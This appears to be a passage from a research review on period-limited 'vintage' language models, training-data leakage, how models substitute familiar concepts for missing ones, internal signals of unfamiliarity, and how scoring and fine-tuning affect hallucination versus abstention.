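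The wording of the questions may matter too. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite everyday questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of GPT-2 XL, a model trained on web text, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. Modern wording can thus put a vintage model at a disadvantage even on a topic that was familiar in 1913, such as baking. Talkie's score hardly changed, however, so wording probably explains little of its gap.

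### Recalling events from before and after the cutoff

Luo and colleagues also asked models directly whether they knew about an event and, if so, what it was and when it took place. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers. To pass the strict test, an answer needed the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed test required only the detail.

| Model and cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
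|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version (1930) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set (1913) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule (1875) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models recalled almost nothing from after their cutoffs. TypewriterLM answered only one of 1,168 questions about this period correctly (0.1%). But it also failed the strict test on about 94% of events before its cutoff, many of which its corpus probably covered. A randomly chosen failure is therefore poor evidence on its own that the corpus lacked the event.

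The marking scheme also gives a zero to answers that are vague, only repeat the question or describe a different event, so the scores don't show how many of the failures were substitutions. An appendix quotes three of TypewriterLM's answers about later events, all of which Luo and colleagues attribute to later text that got into the corpus. In one, the model dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 27 November 1918, but the government publication they identify as the likely source gives 18 October.

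### Lüshi-1840 and the fire-wheel carriage

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model intended to be trained on nothing written after 1840. Liu prompted it with "the fire-wheel carriage is", using a mid-nineteenth-century word for a train. Under greedy decoding, the model continued "so named because it has the force of fire". An earlier version, whose corpus contained much more late text, continued "what is now called a train".

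Liu had meant the earlier version to stop at 1840 as well. Old Chinese texts in open collections usually have no publication date, so a program assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. In the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, it mistook the author's surname for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus mentioned the reigns of late nineteenth-century emperors thousands of times but contained very little Qing dynasty text from before 1840, the period most needed.

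For the new corpus, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 of the 14,934 candidate books from their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters. The rest belonged to Buddhist and Daoist canons, which Liu kept whole. Further rules removed duplicates and suspicious books and passages. This left 12,262 books totaling 1.28 billion characters, on which Liu trained a model with 983 million parameters.

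The answer about fire is less clearly a substitution than talkie's answer about fingers. A steam train does get its force from fire, so the explanation is roughly right, and the model did not replace the train with a more common object. It seems to have built a meaning from the parts of the name, as a reader could with "purple giraffe". A longer continuation might have shown whether the model would describe an engine or a burning cart. The comparison between the two models is also loose, because a quarter of the earlier model's training tokens were arithmetic exercises from an unrelated experiment.

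Another of Liu's prompts produced a plainer substitution. It listed the reign names of Qing emperors in order, ending with Daoguang, whose reign began in 1821. The next name is Xianfeng, from 1851. The earlier model gave the first character of "Xianfeng" a probability of about 14%, higher than any other character. Lüshi-1840 gave it about 0.04% and ranked it 203rd. Where the prompt called for another reign name, Lüshi-1840 supplied ones that were in its corpus, first two from the previous dynasty and then names from the early Qing.

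Liu chose both examples for illustration from a set of fourteen prompts. They show that such continuations occur, but not how often.

### The ratio of 1.38

To measure the cutoff more systematically, Liu used annals of the Qing dynasty that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. Each paragraph describes events of a known year, from 1645 to 1911. Some paragraphs are harder to predict than others for any model, so Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprisal by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. For events up to 1820 the result was 0.958, which means that Lüshi-1840 found the text slightly easier. For events after 1840 it was 1.326. The change between the two periods is

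$$\frac{1.326}{0.958} \approx 1.38,$$

with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.44. The same calculation for four other modern general-purpose models gave between 0.99 and 1.01.

That comparison alone does not prove that the cutoff caused the rise. The ratio was also 1.09 for the earlier model, whose training data included late material, and for a GPT-2 model whose corpus included the test annals. Models trained mainly on old texts may predict late Qing writing less well for other reasons.

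Liu therefore trained three smaller models of 294 million parameters, with the same design and number of training steps but different corpora:

| Corpus | Change in relative surprisal after 1840 |
|---|---|
| Books not labelled as Qing, so in effect up to 1644 | 1.09 |
| The corpus of Lüshi-1840 | 1.33 |
| The same corpus plus later court records and books | 1.16 |

The added material made up only 2.7% of the third corpus but removed about half of the rise. For events in each decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, the second and third models' surprisal differed by no more than 2%. The second model's surprisal was 7% higher in the 1820s, when the added court records begin, and 10% to 20% higher from the 1840s on. A repeat of the second model stayed within 3% of the first run in every decade. This is good evidence that the measure responds to whether particular texts are present.

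The ratio can be misleading, as the first model's low figure shows. That model was trained on the least Qing text of the three, yet its surprisal rose least after 1840. Its surprisal on the annals of earlier Qing years was already so high that it could not rise much further on later ones.

### Coverage of sources

Lüshi-1840's surprisal also starts to rise before its 1840 cutoff. Relative to the modern model's, it climbs from 0.88 for events of the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.20 for the 1840s. Liu traces this to the court chronicles that make up much of the Qing material. Each reign's chronicle came out only after the emperor's death, and the one covering 1821 to 1850 dates from 1856. The corpus therefore includes some books from the 1820s and 1830s but lacks the main official record of those years.

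The test annals draw heavily on such chronicles, so the probe largely measures how much of the annals' source material a model trained on. In the annals' text on events up to 1820, 17% of six-character sequences also occur in the training corpus, compared with 2–4% in the text on events after the 1840s. A model that had learned official phrases could have lower surprisal without having learned more about the events. On events after 1840, the model trained without Qing books had 17% higher surprisal than the one trained with them, although neither corpus was supposed to cover those years.

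Liu's test of courtesy names separates these two kinds of learning more clearly. Educated Chinese men took these names in addition to their given names, and models had to choose a person's courtesy name from four options. Lüshi-1840 was right for 82% of people who died before 1800 and 35% of those born in 1840 or later. The three smaller models all got about a third right for people born after 1840, whether or not their training text included the later court records. Court records rarely give courtesy names, so the added text had made the period's events more predictable without supplying these facts.

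Polish models show another weakness of surprisal. Kocur (2026, *Wieszcz-XIX*) trained models of up to 349 million parameters on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. He compared their surprisal on 14 later terms, such as "smartphone" and "Gestapo", with their surprisal on 14 terms from the period, such as "telegraph" and "rouble". Each term ended a short sentence written for it. The largest model's surprisal averaged 3.95 bits per byte on the later terms and 0.89 on the period terms, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. Kocur had used these later terms to find and remove modern documents, but 14 others, including "penicillin" and "helicopter", gave almost the same result.

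However, the Polish for "Second World War" scored only 0.73, lower than the average period term. Its words were all ordinary in 1900, so the model could easily predict the phrase even though its corpus was meant to exclude every text about that war. The same could happen with "digital computer". A phrase can therefore have low surprisal even when the concept is completely absent from the corpus.

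### What vintage models write instead

Kocur also gave his largest model eight prompts that required a fact from after 1918 to complete correctly. It continued all of them fluently and, by his account, turned each modern subject into its nearest equivalent from the period. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one. It placed the 1944 Warsaw Uprising in 1830/1, the date of an earlier uprising in the city.

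These answers change with the missing concept, which suggests that the model produced them by similarity instead of giving an average answer to questions about dates. Eight prompts are too few to give a reliable rate, though. If the true rate were 80%, eight randomly drawn prompts would all produce substitutions about one time in six. Kocur also chose the prompts himself instead of drawing them at random.

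In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on text from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". They read this as evidence that Victorians associated calculation with vitality, and link it to the actuarial tables of the period. One answer is weak support for that reading, and a person who calculated for a living would be a closer match for the word "computer" than an enlarged organ. In Luo and colleagues' recall test, a TimeCapsule model of the same size passed the strict test on none of 394 events from before its cutoff, so it also gives wrong answers about subjects its corpus could have covered. Medical works make up 7% of the documents in the corpus, and the answer may be a common medical phrase used in the wrong context.

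Without a search of the corpus, an answer that misses a concept can easily be mistaken for proof that the concept was absent. When Luo and colleagues asked one version of TypewriterLM what "matches" means, it answered with "the act of matching or adjusting any thing in competition". Matches for lighting fires were common well before 1913, so an older sense of the word had probably outweighed this one. Talkie's answer about fingers could have a similar cause if any text about electronic computers got through its filter.

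A vintage model can also use a concept missing from its corpus if the prompt supplies enough of it. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. When shown a function that shifted each letter forward five places, one model wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The vintage models' correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the web did far better.

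### Leakage

Each vintage corpus described here has some known or suspected leakage, which is text from after the cutoff. When a user asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office after the cutoff, in 1933, and listed laws from his New Deal. *Introducing talkie* presents this answer as the 13-billion-parameter model's in one place but attributes the knowledge to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another. It also reports that the larger model had learned details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

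The leaked concept is rare in the corpus rather than absent, and talkie's answer looks like one about a rare concept. The model dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935, although Congress passed it in 1933. A researcher who assumed the corpus contained nothing later than 1930 would misread both the correct parts of the answer and the errors.

Much leakage comes from misleading dates. Luo and colleagues found that library catalogues often date a periodical by its first issue. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so a volume that mentioned the Civil Rights Act of 1964 could pass a filter with a 1913 cutoff. Their first version of TypewriterLM described the act. Old books can also contain modern introductions and footnotes. One medical classic in Liu's corpus still has 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

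Searching for modern words helps identify documents that are too late, but old books can also contain later dates. Kocur found a loan of 1908 with repayments until 1968, and an encyclopedia in which the transcription software had read 1289 as 1989. After reading many suspicious passages in context, he excluded 3,733 documents, including duplicates, or about 2.5% of the text. He later identified 90 more documents that were certainly too late, mostly modern translations of older works.

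A check also has to use different clues from those used in the cleaning. In Liu's corpus, a search for most of the names and phrases that the cleaning rules targeted found nothing, which only confirmed that the rules had run. A search for other clues found prefaces from the 1840s, Japanese editors' notes from as late as 1928 and at least four books that appeared to be later than 1840. None of Liu's tests on the finished model would have revealed this later material, and only one of them, the list of reign names, had exposed the much heavier contamination of the earlier model.

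Post-training can also introduce modern material. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and after this stage an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only training responses whose words came from a particular old passage or a short list of grammatical words. This should keep modern vocabulary out of the answers, though modern models still wrote some of the questions and selected the examples.

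### Removing a subject instead of a period

Developers can also remove one subject from an otherwise modern corpus. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models scored close to random guessing on multiple-choice questions about that subject, while their general abilities stayed about the same.

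Comparing filtered and unfiltered models avoids some of the problems of comparing talkie with its twin, because both models share the same modern language and most of the same text. The comparison also confirms that removing documents can remove the knowledge. But a multiple-choice score shows little about substitution. With four options, a model would score about 25% if it picked at random, and it could score the same if it always picked the option with the most familiar words. To tell these apart, one would have to examine which wrong options the model chose, or let it answer freely.

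### What a count of substitutions would need

None of the papers on talkie, TypewriterLM, Lüshi-1840 or the Polish models measures how often a model replaces a concept missing from its training corpus with another one. Together, they contain most of what such a study would need.

A test of such a model would start with a list of concepts chosen before anyone saw the model's answers. Researchers would search the corpus for each concept and drop any that appeared. They would also need a matched set of concepts that the corpus does cover, such as the telegraph to match the telephone in a corpus that ends in 1875. If the model replaced 60% of the absent concepts with something more familiar, but also 45% of the matched ones, absence would explain at most about 15 percentage points, and reporting only the 60% would be misleading.

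A stronger version would train a second model on the same corpus plus a small set of documents about the absent concepts, as Liu did with court records. If the substitutions disappeared, the missing documents would be the likely cause. It would also use several wordings of each prompt and collect many samples.

Someone would also have to sort the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. "So named because it has the force of fire" is a partial description, "1830/1" refers to a different event, and a "hypertrophied lung" may be little more than noise. The sorters would need the corpus at hand, because readers are poor judges of what belongs to a period. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two humanities scholars genuine Victorian passages, each mistook about 40% of them for machine text. Researchers could then check whether each substitute was more common in the corpus than the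 alternatives, and whether it was similar to the missing concept.

### Modern material inserted into old text

Modern models make the opposite substitution when they work with old text, because the historical wording or fact is often rare in their training data and a modern one fits much of the same context. Levine and colleagues encountered this problem when transcribing books for talkie. Newer transcription systems, which use a language model to interpret the scan, read difficult pages more accurately than older software but sometimes inserted modern facts. A vintage model trained on such a transcription would learn those facts as if they had been in the original book.

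Spelling gives a cleaner measurement because each form can be counted. Before 1918, many Polish publications wrote *-cya* at the end of words that now end in *-cja*. Kocur asked two modern base models to continue text under a heading that described it as a newspaper excerpt from 1905 in the old spelling. They used the modern form about 97% and 98% of the time. When he put four real passages in the old spelling before the prompt, the modern form fell to 45% for Bielik, the stronger model, and 77% for papuGaPT2. Kocur's own largest model used the modern form 3% of the time after the same passages. Bielik could produce the old form, so its remaining modern spellings seem to come from a common form outweighing a rare one.

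Historical answers show a similar preference. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, built 866 questions from English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. In one of their tests, they compared the probability a model gave to a real answer from the period with the probabilities of several alternatives, which were factually wrong or in the wrong style. The table shows how often the real answer came first:

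| Model | Filling a gap in a text | Open-ended answers | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base version | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Each question has between three and seven false alternatives, so random guessing would be right at least 12.5% of the time. Qwen scored below 12.5% in the first two columns, so it tended to favour the false alternatives. It did much better on questions of knowledge and inference, where style probably matters less. The figures combine anachronistic wording with other faults in the alternatives, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for modern substitutions.

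When models wrote their own answers, Talkie lost its advantage and commercial models did better than the vintage ones, although Underwood and colleagues found none of them fully persuasive. Instructions may not be enough to close the remaining gap. According to Liu's summary, an earlier paper by Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, from 2025, argued that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism from a modern model. Grigorian and Yaghoobian give the example of GPT-5.1 defining an aeroplane as "a vehicle soaring above the clouds" in a simulation set in 1875. The definition is acceptable today, but writers in 1875 had no such vehicle to describe.

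## Whether the model registers the gap and says so

When talkie explained digital computers in terms of fingers, nothing in the reply suggested that the question was unusual. A model might fail to signal that a concept is unfamiliar for several reasons. Its internal state may be the same for an unfamiliar concept as for a familiar one. If the state does differ, later parts of the network may not use the difference, or they may use it in a way that doesn't make "I don't know" a likely continuation, such as by making the answer vaguer.

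### Higher perplexity, no expressions of doubt

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for both a signal and expressions of doubt in one model. They trained a network of 318 million parameters from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no post-training, and measured its perplexity on three groups of 92 historical prompts. The first group described real events, such as a Han general marching out from Longxi. The second described invented events, such as a Tang emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire. The third added an invented deed to a real event. In one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flying.

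Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the real figures with invented deeds. Roughly speaking, the model gave each token of an invented event 2.4 times less probability than each token of a real one. GPT-2 models showed the same order in English, and the gap grew with model size. However, the two smallest of three Japanese models had higher perplexity on real events than on invented ones.

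Chen and colleagues generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counted expressions of doubt such as "not known" and "never heard of". These appeared in 3.5% of continuations for unfamiliar questions and 8.3% for familiar ones. They trace the higher rate for familiar questions to a courtesy in old texts, where an official says "this foolish minister does not know" and then answers in detail. The model had learned the phrase as part of this kind of exchange.

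They call this last comparison "suggestive rather than definitive" because it rests on seven checkpoints of a single training run, which are not independent. The safer result is that none of the eight models expressed doubt significantly more often on unfamiliar questions. But the English test used only 30 questions and the Japanese one ten, so the tests could have missed a modest difference, and counting set phrases misses doubt expressed in other words.

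The model's answers about modern things resemble talkie's. When asked how a computer is made, it described a method that uses a large cup or two fingers. When asked what Bitcoin is, it wrote about the jades that nobles presented at court. That reply uses two of the three characters in the Chinese word for Bitcoin, with older meanings.

### What perplexity measures

Researchers calculate perplexity from the probabilities a model assigns to a text, so it can rise without the model being aware that it doesn't know something. An n-gram model, which is built from counts of word sequences, has no such awareness, but it would also assign a low probability to "conquer the Arab Empire" if it had never seen the phrase.

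Familiar wording could explain much of the difference. The phrase about the march from Longxi occurs 40 times in the corpus, while the one about campaigning against the Arab Empire never occurs. Chen and colleagues show that the model had not memorised any of the real prompts in full, since each appeared at most once, but it could have memorised parts of them.

No level of perplexity separates what the model has learned from what it has not. A broader set of ordinary Classical Chinese prompts averaged 229, about three times the figure for invented events. GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 7.9 on a sentence that called Napoleon the first person to send an email, lower than its average of 10.2 on real events. Even among the matched historical prompts, the scores for real and invented events overlap. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a random invented event would have a higher perplexity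 than a random real one only about 77% of the time.

The test for doubt is also an odd one to give a base model. In one prompt, the explorer Zhang Qian returned from India and presented the art of flying. The model added that the emperor "was greatly pleased", which is how a chronicle with that opening might continue. A model that stopped to object would predict chronicles less accurately. Chen and colleagues conclude that models must be explicitly trained to admit ignorance. That is plausible, but none of the eight models had such training, so the experiment doesn't compare them with one that did.

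### Features for known and unknown names

To find out whether a network uses a signal, researchers can change the signal and see whether the output changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 models and repeated it with Llama 3.1. They read the hidden state with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the state as a sum of features:

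$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where $x$ is the state, $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the activities are zero, which makes it easier to see what each feature responds to.

The researchers asked the base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other for all four kinds of entity. The features that separated the groups best were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan", and another responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

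Odd spellings and titles can't be the whole explanation, because the feature for unknown names also responded to Wilson Brown, an ordinary name for a player who does not exist. It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, although a few of those titles may have appeared in the training text for other reasons.

Next, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the chat model's state. When they boosted the feature for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, whereas before it had declined only some. When they boosted the feature for known names, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss before.

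These changes were large, about twice the length of the state itself, and their effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama. Changes that large could produce behaviour that the feature seldom causes on its own. Removing the feature is a better test of its normal role. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

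The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Boosting the feature made them attend less, even to famous names.

Other researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Training on the corpus had apparently already produced the signal, and post-training connected it to refusal. This would explain how a base model like Chen and colleagues' could respond differently to invented history without expressing doubt about it.

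However, Gemma's answers did not fully reflect whether it recognised an entity. When Ferrando and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew a given entity, it favoured "yes" even for unknown ones.

### When a familiar name switches refusal off

Another group of researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. In a chat, a set of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no sports figure of that name. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When asked about Michael Jordan in a chat, it answered basketball because the familiar-name features suppressed the refusal. When the researchers boosted those features for the Batkin question,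 the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

This mechanism responds to the name, but the model should answer only if it has learned the relevant fact. Suppose the "can't answer" features start at a strength of 2 and the model declines whenever they stay above zero. An unknown name subtracts nothing, so the model declines. Michael Jordan's name subtracts 3, so it answers. If a fairly well-known researcher's name subtracts 2.5, the model also answers, whether or not it has learned the fact in question.

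Something similar seems to have happened when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. The model answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous.

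In Karpathy's case, the model replaced a missing fact with a common concept from the right field. Its familiarity with his name allowed it to answer and narrowed the choice to deep learning, so asking about a more obscure author would have been safer.

The account is still incomplete. Boosting the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

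Networks may also carry a weaker signal about whether the answer itself is right. In a chat version of Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They compared its activity just before right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model gave the wrong answers despite this signal.

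### Testing models on invented concepts

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested how often models accept a concept that does not exist. They recombined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", "Battle for Wagner" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any name that occurred in Dolma, a corpus of more than two trillion tokens. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer was an abstention, and they counted any other answer as a hallucination.

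Six models answered the full set, and 15 others answered parts of it. The six accepted the concept in 16.2% of answers when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Over all questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. These two models are similar in size, so differences in their training probably matter a great deal.

The gap between the two questions was often wider in the smaller test of invented terms:

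| Model | Accepted the term when asked if it exists | Accepted it when asked its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

GPT-OSS almost always answered that a term did not exist when asked directly, but it explained two in five terms when the question assumed they existed. The model may register the gap but use that signal only when asked whether the term exists. But the question "Does the term actually exist?" also hints that the answer is no, and a model could follow that hint without recognising anything about the term.

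Larger models were not reliably better. Within the Qwen 3 family, abstention mostly improved up to 14 billion parameters, then worsened at 32 billion. Reasoning models tended to accept invented concepts, although GPT-OSS did better on a medium reasoning setting than on a low one. Jung and Gonen could score only the reasoning-model runs that finished, and some runs ran out of space before giving an answer.

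Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B were the best at rejecting invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more often on common real ones. Their success may therefore come partly from abstaining more in general.

Jung and Gonen also compared the invented concepts with real ones that occurred at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept (technical terms or named entities), abstention rates for invented and rare concepts were correlated at 0.755. For invented and common concepts (at least 500 occurrences), the correlation was 0.322. This supports using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones, since a model that accepts many invented concepts as real is likely to attempt many questions about rare ones. But an answer about a rare concept may be correct, unlike one that treats an invented concept as real, and the correlation measures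 only how often models attempt an answer.

Some of the invented terms also have a sensible meaning. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list because it never occurs in Dolma, but levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflamed skin. A model that explained the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug would be working out the meaning from the parts, as a reader does with "purple giraffe". Under the scoring rules, a model can break a term into parts and offer a guess, but an explanation that isn't presented as a guess counts as a hallucination.

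Even when models abstained, their replies sometimes contained false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found false information about related concepts in 11. For example, a model can deny that a festival exists and then recommend another that doesn't exist either.

### Why test scores reward guessing

If the signal exists before post-training, developers could in principle train a model to abstain whenever it appears. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests encourages models to guess instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, guessing a person's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

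Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses and gets six of them right. The second scores 76 to the first one's 70, although it has given 24 false answers. A developer who chose between them by score would release the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination will not help much while most of the main ones still reward guessing. Search, a common remedy for rare facts, does not remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search fails.

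They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. For a chosen threshold $t$, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model has 80% confidence in its answer, its expected score from answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so it should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as two points, which appears to be a slip, because its formula gives three. A penalty of two would set the threshold at two-thirds.) Under the three-point penalty, the cautious model in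 the earlier example still scores 70, but the one that guesses drops to 4.

Stating the threshold matters because no single level of caution suits every use. If a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, models that guess more score better when the penalty is small and worse when it is large. If the question gives the threshold, one model can adapt to each, provided its confidence matches how often it is right. The scoring rule does not create that match, so a model that is at least as confident about Karpathy's paper as about Jordan's sport will answer both questions at any threshold.

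### Training a model to abstain

Kalai and colleagues reason from the scoring rules and do not compare models trained under different ones. An earlier experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, comes close to that comparison. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning on trivia questions with two sets of rewards. Both sets gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, but only one of them also deducted 3 points for "I don't know"; the other deducted nothing for it.

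Under the first set of rewards, abstaining is never better than guessing. Under the second, answering has a positive expected reward only if $2p - 3(1-p) > 0$, which requires a confidence $p$ above 60%. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first rewards guessed more often, while the other more often admitted that it didn't know.

Supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers, had a similar effect. The researchers first measured how familiar each trivia question was by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies:

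1. The first copy trained on the correct answer to every question. On unfamiliar test questions, it mostly gave wrong answers.
2. For the second copy, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". It gave that reply more and more often as the test questions became less familiar.
3. The third copy trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but the researchers placed them without regard to familiarity. How often it abstained did not depend on whether it was likely to know the answer.

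The third copy has the same problem as a corpus in which people answer a random 30% of birthday questions with "I don't know." The phrase appears more often, but it is no better an indication of whether the speaker knows the answer.

Kang and colleagues attribute these results to blind guessing by the model. When a model is fine-tuned on questions whose answers it never learned, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are typical for such questions. It then gives those answers to other unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the right answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C, and the model divided its probability between B and C on new unfamiliar questions. The same tendency makes an image network label a blurred fox "dog", except that here the fallback answer comes from a small part of the fine-tuning data instead of the whole training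 set.

Fine-tuning on correct answers can teach a model to invent facts. If the examples include detailed biographies of people the model has never learned about, it learns to respond to unfamiliar names with detailed biographies. The right training answer also depends on the model, because one model may have learned a fact that another hasn't.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty when another network assigns the rewards, because this reward model can also be unfamiliar with the subject. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model whose unfamiliar examples were all true statements, and it then tended to rate unfamiliar falsehoods as true. A language model trained on its rewards would be rewarded for making up claims. The researchers got more factual biographies and descriptions of book and film plots with reward models that avoided overrating unfamiliar claims.

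These experiments used a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, but they show that a model can learn to abstain selectively. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model tended to get it wrong, even if the model had stored the fact but couldn't readily recall it. Training of this kind could therefore also teach a model to decline questions it might have answered with more reasoning.

### Abstention in frontier models

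*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 professional and academic topics. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. The overall score runs from −100 to 100. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

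Scores have risen quickly since. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in the spring of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's new model scored 54 on an updated version of the test. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 as the next best, with 48 and 46.

Models with similar total scores can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly and how often they abstain. Subtracting the total score from the percentage of right answers gives the percentage of wrong ones, and the rest are abstentions. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon are instead calculated from its score and the 4.2% hallucination rate reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Artificial Analysis defines that rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did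 not get right. The last column shows the score for the same answers under the three-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score | Score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (autumn 2026) | 56% | 2% | 42% | 54 | 50 |

On a conventional test, with no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 12 points. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would lose by 8, and with a three-point penalty, by 48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, because the models were not told about the three-point penalty and might have abstained more if they had been.

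The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon are also less certain than the others. Voss, who writes for a small news site, calls Carbon's rate the lowest among models that got at least 45% right. Artificial Analysis reports the lowest rate of all for a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Both could be true only if Argon got fewer than 45% right or the two lists date from different updates.

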